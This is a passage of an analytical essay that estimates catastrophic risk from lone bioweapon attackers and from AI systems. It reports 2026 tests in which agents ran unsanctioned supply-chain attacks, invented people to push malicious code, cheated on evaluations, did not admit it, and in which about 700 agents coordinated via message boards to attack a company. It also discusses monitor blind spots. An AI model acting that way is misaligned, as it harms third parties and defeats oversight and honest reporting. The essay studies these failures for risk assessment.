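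The number of successes also depends on how long people persist. Righetti estimates that, of people willing to spend a month on an attack, about a third would keep going for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. Survey answers imply that, at present, 63% of successes among STEM graduates would come from people who put in at least a year. To raise the number of successes much, AI would have to help the many people who give up within six months, not just the most determined.

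Willingness to attack is the most uncertain input. Righetti's range for biologists is 0.03 to 3 per million per year. Past cases suggest about 0.01 per million for STEM graduates. Righetti's rough comparison is plots to assassinate American presidents, at about 0.1 per million Americans. Many of the experts and forecasters surveyed gave much higher figures, some of which Righetti considers unreasonable.

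Righetti chooses 0.03 for STEM graduates and ten times that for biologists, who are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. But the tenfold difference is a judgment, and without it the estimate for today would fall by about two thirds.

We can check the figure for STEM graduates against the cases Hadshar found. If 20 million people each have a 0.03-in-a-million chance of trying per year, we would expect about 18 attempts in thirty years, but she found about two comparable people. Undetected plots could explain the difference. It could also be that the few capable graduates are more willing to try than the rest, since the model applies the rate only to them. If neither explanation holds, the estimate for this group is about nine times too high.

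The rate is nonetheless close to Bostrom's guess. Over forty years of adult life, 0.03 per million per year adds up to about one person in a million, which is his guess at the size of the apocalyptic residual. The model's risk estimate is much lower than his because it multiplies that small share by the even smaller share who could succeed, while Bostrom imagines a technology that anyone could use.

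Willingness can also change from year to year. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. But Righetti reports that the Covid pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State.

The 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic includes a factor that all attackers share, so their outcomes are not independent. Righetti assumes a 40% chance that at least one known virus is suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. These multiply to 16%, which the report rounds up to 20%. The second and third chances may differ between attackers, but the first is the same for all of them. If no known virus is suitable, every attacker who relies on one will fail.

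Treating this 40% as shared uncertainty lowers the thirty-year risk with AI help from 26% to about 21%, and the hundred-year risk from 63% to 37%. The risk calculated this way can never go above 40% unless somebody discovers a suitable virus. Compounding the yearly figure is therefore a reasonable approximation for a few decades but not for much longer.

### How other estimates compare

For its 2025 survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several new abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

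The survey's estimates are higher than Righetti's, even though its death threshold is ten times higher. One reason may be that "human-caused" also covers accidents, states and larger groups. The similarity between the two sets of results is only weak confirmation, because Righetti used answers from the same 46 experts and 22 forecasters to help choose the model's inputs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts also expected a combination of safeguards to bring the risk back close to where it had started. Developers would have to keep the most advanced models private and protect them against misuse, and companies that sell synthetic genes would have to screen their customers and orders. The experts expected this result whether AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make an influenza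 virus.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk of a far worse outcome, human extinction, using three methods. The first is an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about one in 4,600 a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that these answers were probably highly subjective.

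Their second method starts from a risk assessment of research on dangerous viruses in the United States, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. This gives a yearly chance of extinction between one in 60 million and one in 1.3 million.

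The third method extrapolates from past attacks. In terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, attacks with ten times as many casualties are about a third as common. If the same pattern continues far beyond any attack on record, the share of attacks that kill more than five billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 14 in a million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks that deadly would lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of about one in 700,000 a year. Applying the same reasoning to war gives about one in two million.

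The extrapolation is fragile because the largest attacks in the data had thousands of casualties, so the pattern has to hold for attacks up to a million times larger. The pattern also covers only attacks that harm at least one person, while most of the incidents behind the figure of one a year harmed nobody. Both problems might make the result too high. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the main source of future danger is that many more people may become able to make such weapons, which historical data don't reflect.

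The table compares the central estimates. The thirty-year figures assume that each yearly chance is constant.

| Event | Per year | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker causes an epidemic (over 10,000 deaths), today | 0.15% | 4.4% |
| The same, with AI help | 1.0% | 26% |
| Human-caused epidemic (over 100,000 deaths), experts' estimate | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| The same, with new AI abilities | 1.5% | 36% |
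| Extinction from an engineered pandemic, 2008 survey | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| Extinction from terrorism, extrapolated | 0.00014% | 0.004% |

The two estimates of extinction differ by a factor of more than 150, and the lowest figure from the second method is 14,000 times smaller than the survey's. Righetti's disagreement with the other experts looks minor by comparison. Researchers can roughly estimate the risk of a serious epidemic by breaking it into steps and comparing each step with something that has happened, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how often such an epidemic would end civilization.

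Righetti's figure with AI help is also about the same as the central estimate for an accidental war between the United States and Russia. On these estimates, the two governments create about as much danger each year as 981,000 people who could make a virus, and a nuclear war would probably kill many more people than the average epidemic in the model.

### A test with novices

Researchers can directly measure only a few of the inputs, including whether AI can help beginners in a laboratory. In a randomized trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the work of making a virus. Of those given AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without AI.

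These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could easily hide a moderate effect. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Righetti's scenario requires a 10-point improvement, which is just outside that range, so the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not provide one that large.

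A smaller improvement could still matter. If AI raised the success rate of STEM graduates from 1% to 6%, and nothing else in Righetti's model changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would double from 0.16% to 0.32%. The trial's results do not rule out a gain of that size.

The trial's results cannot be used directly as inputs to the model. The novices without AI succeeded more often than the 1% rate that Righetti assumes for STEM graduates, but the organizers gave them a laboratory, while the model's figure allows for people who give up early. The trial also did not test whether anyone would attempt an attack or could carry one out unnoticed.

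The organization Active Site ran the trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted its results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. This is a reason to give some weight to superforecasters' generally lower estimates of biological risk, although predicting one experiment is very different from predicting an epidemic. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together.

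They also said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would expect the chance of an outbreak to double. Righetti's model produces nearly the same increase. Raising the success rate of STEM graduates fivefold, with everything else fixed, multiplies the risk by only 1.8, because most of today's risk comes from biologists whom the change does not affect.

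AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones. A useful repeat would need more participants. If the true success rates were 5% without AI and 10% with it, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

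## How AI systems behave over many runs

It is easier to estimate p for AI systems than for people, because a developer can run a model thousands of times in a day and count how often it misbehaves, while a laboratory trial with 800 novices would take months to organize. But it is harder to say what counts as a separate draw, because runs of a model all use the same weights, unlike people with the same technology, who have different lives and different reasons to act. A flaw that makes one run dangerous is present in all the others, even if it shows only in certain circumstances.

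### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, while models in service answer billions a day. By the rule of three, a test of that size with no failures gives almost no information about failures that happen once in a million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it usually refuses might get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. An ordinary test samples only one answer per query, so it would probably record a pass whether the chance was one in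 100 or one in a billion.

If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each receives one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the usual formula with a different p for each draw. Much of the total often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. To forecast behavior in deployment, a tester who has seen only a thousand queries therefore has to predict how bad the worst query in a million will be.

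Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. They then plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. According to extreme value theory, these points should lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions, so they extend the line to make the forecast.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third of its current value each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

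| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harmful answers. But across 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be roughly one in ten.

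The team, mostly employees of the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models. They generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

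Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases where forecasts are most useful, when no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

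The method can fail in several ways. Ten queries are a small sample, and a different test set might have a different top ten. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further. They also assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for a model. Updating the forecast with real queries during deployment would reduce this problem. The formula also multiplies the chances together, which is reasonable for separate conversations but not for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that can send one another messages.

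### Rates measured in 2026

Some tests of AI agents find misbehaviour often enough to measure its rate without extrapolating. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. Nobody had asked for them, and the targets lay outside the assigned task. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous hacking.

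If the runs are independent, even Sol's lower rate of 6.3% gives a 51% chance of at least one attack in 11 runs (1 − 0.937^11).

| Runs | At least one attack, 6.3% per run | At least one attack, 29.2% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 18% | 65% |
| 11 | 51% | 98% |
| 50 | 96% | nearly 100% |

This calculation also assumes that every run has the same chance of an attack. If a model always attacked in one of sixteen scenarios and never in the others, its average attack rate would still be about 6.3%, but someone who ran one of the other scenarios 11 times would see no attacks.

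AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents acted on the real internet. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, again with the filters off. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

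Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, but this average describes none of the models well. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts at the exercise, a rate of 21%. The other involved Sol, which made 35 attempts, a rate of 2.9%. The remaining five models had 44 runs in total, all clean, or fewer than nine each on average. Nine clean runs rule out only rates above about 28%, so these models may have been no safer than Mythos 5.

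The ten runs were not independent. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. It also reports that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and that later agents found and used accounts and files that agent left behind. Treating all 122 runs as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14% for the overall rate, but the true uncertainty is wider because some runs influenced others.

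A third set of figures comes from OpenAI's own simulations, reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. In 54,218 simulated tasks, serious misbehaviour was flagged 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's flagged behaviour included reading workplace messages and changing a live system without permission.

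| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI simulation, filters off | 29.2% | 6.3% | – |
| AISI exercise on the real internet, filters off | – | 2.9% | 21% |
| OpenAI's simulated tasks | 0.06% | 0.13% | – |

Sol's rate differs by a factor of almost fifty between the first and last rows. Astra looks nearly five times worse than Sol in one simulation and about twice as good in the other. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests counted different things, but they mean that a model has no single p that a researcher could measure once and enter in the formula.

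### From tests to ordinary use

AISI designed its conditions to show the most a model can do, and several of them probably raised the rate of misbehaviour. The agents in the July exercise had open internet access and no filters, which is not how the public uses these models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards breaking the rules, although some agents broke them even when they had what they needed. AISI also cannot be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than part of a test.

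To convert a test rate into a rate for ordinary use, we would need to know how often similar conditions arise and how many attacks the filters stop. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 10,000 resembles AISI's simulation and that the filters block nine attacks in ten. Astra's 29.2% would then become about one unblocked attack in 340,000 runs, or about three in a million runs.

OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office settings. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes in a correction of 9 September that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The correction also clarifies how one test, which tempts the model to misbehave, relates to the model's training. That relation matters because a model may do well in situations like those it trained on and still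 do badly elsewhere.

Tests can also miss misbehaviour that did occur. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on hacking exercises by breaking the rules or going outside the task. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats the counts as lower bounds. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

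The same analysis found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. If so, nobody can predict the next model's cheating rate by extending a trend, and a record of safe runs with one model may be weak evidence about its successor. More capable models could also do more damage even if they cheat at the same rate.

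All these events are far from catastrophes. Most of the rates measure how often a system attempts something harmful, but the risk also depends on the success rate s, which these tests don't estimate for anything that could end civilization. Even for the much smaller harms in AISI's July exercise, 19 independent attempts without success would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 15%. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. But if the worst attempt had succeeded, it would have put malicious code in one software project, which is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

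### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work isolated from one another joined in a single attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given such exercises began looking for ways to cheat.

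Some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI scored the exercises. They recognized the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

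Seven hundred of at least 20,000 agents joined the attack, a rate of no more than 3.5%. If the agents had acted independently at that rate, we would expect about 19 attackers among the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Instead, at least 480 of those 533 joined, more than 90%.

Some of this difference could arise without any communication, because shared causes could make a whole group likely to misbehave. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of Sol. Many had been given the same kind of impossible exercise and had read the same description of the scoring. An OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations.

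The timing also points to the messages as a cause. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed that part of the attack worked, then rose rapidly to over 90%. Some agents also directed others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. In the terms used earlier for imitation, each new attacker inspired more than one other on average, until few agents on the board were left to recruit.

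Sol supplied about a tenth of the records that investigators collected from users of the board, but only about a twentieth of the attackers. This suggests that its agents joined roughly half as often as copies of the research model. Some still joined, so using two different models did not keep the failures separate.

### Why one incident cannot measure the correlation

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can fail together, but we cannot infer from it how strongly their behaviour is linked in general. Statisticians measure this link with a correlation, which is 0 if two agents are independent and 1 if they always do the same thing. Estimating it requires data on how often large groups of agents misbehave and how often similar groups do not, and the 700 attackers in this incident count as only one group.

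Suppose that whenever an attack like this begins, each agent on the board has an independent 90% chance of joining, and that agents attack nothing otherwise. Then the correlation depends on how often such attacks begin when agents find a message board.

| How often an attack begins | Average chance that an agent attacks | Correlation between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 90% | 0 |
| Every second time | 45% | 0.82 |
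| One time in 100 | 0.9% | 0.90 |

All three rows are consistent with one incident in which 90% of agents joined. In the first row, every group is extremely dangerous, and knowing what one agent did doesn't help predict what the others will do. In the last row, the average agent is fairly safe, but when one attacks, nearly all the others do too.

Other incidents might help to distinguish these cases. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the company's models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May 2026, which makes the July board look less like a one-off. But the investigation did not cover the earlier boards, and it does not report how many groups of agents found a way to communicate and did nothing harmful with it. Harmless groups are also less likely to attract investigators.

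The counts are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site to go through more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They believe they obtained a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the agents probably made errors they did not catch. Such errors might change the figure of 700 somewhat, but they could not reduce the number of attackers from 480 out of 533 to 19.

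### When different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes despite differences in training and design, so using several of them may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, 71 models answered over 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set, which had more options per question and covered 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

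Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. For the first set of questions, Kim and colleagues' statistical model implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues, in concurrent work with a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

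These percentages measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong, not how often they fail together. Part of the agreement could come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models, because some wrong options are tempting to almost anyone and a very accurate model may get only the trickiest questions wrong. Choosing a wrong answer in an exam is also very different from joining an attack.

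A hiring experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to the problem of defence. They simulated 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, the probability that every firm rejected a given applicant would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm, about sixty times as many. Some of them may have been unsuitable, in which case rejecting them everywhere was correct, but the 20 rankings still did not give applicants 20 separate chances.

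The same thing could happen if 20 AI systems were checking for attacks. An attack that looks harmless to one may look harmless to most of the others, so multiplying their individual chances of missing it could make the defence seem far stronger than it is.

### A million copies of one model

For copies of a single model, we can calculate how much a correlation reduces the number of separate draws. If each pair of n copies has a correlation of ρ, the share of them that misbehaves is as unpredictable as it would be among

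n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent systems. For a million copies, this gives:

| Correlation between copies | Equivalent number of independent systems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 10 |

Even a correlation too weak to notice in a small test makes a million copies of an AI system behave much more like a thousand independent systems than like a million. This reduces some risks and increases others. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the copies are independent, about 10,000 misbehave every day, and the other 990,000 are available to stop them. If they are perfectly correlated, none misbehave on 99 days out of 100, and all million misbehave on the remaining day.

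The link between copies lowers the daily risk from near certainty to 1% if one misbehaving copy is enough for a catastrophe, but raises it from almost zero to 1% if most of the copies must misbehave. Real copies are presumably somewhere between fully independent and fully linked, since they work on different tasks and choose their words partly at random. The July incident shows how messages can push them towards being fully linked without any change to the model.

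The argument that many AI systems are safer than a few depends on defenders that still work when attackers appear. Suppose ten monitoring systems each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only one attack in ten billion gets past all of them. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 5% of attacks get through, however many monitors there are. Like the unstoppable attacks discussed earlier, the blind spot sets a minimum for s.

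Wijk and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they used copies of Sol to analyse an incident in which other copies of Sol had taken part. They found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

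Wijk and colleagues saw no specific evidence that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They worried that reading about agents that worked together against the rules might make an analyst more inclined to do the same. If so, an attack could weaken the defenders just because they have to study it. A monitor built on a different model would probably be a more independent check, although the hiring experiment suggests it would be less independent than one might expect.

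A developer that still controls every copy of a model can correct or withdraw them all at once, which is impossible with a million people. OpenAI, for example, says it deactivated and encrypted the research model after the July incident. But the developer has to discover the flaw before the copies act on it.
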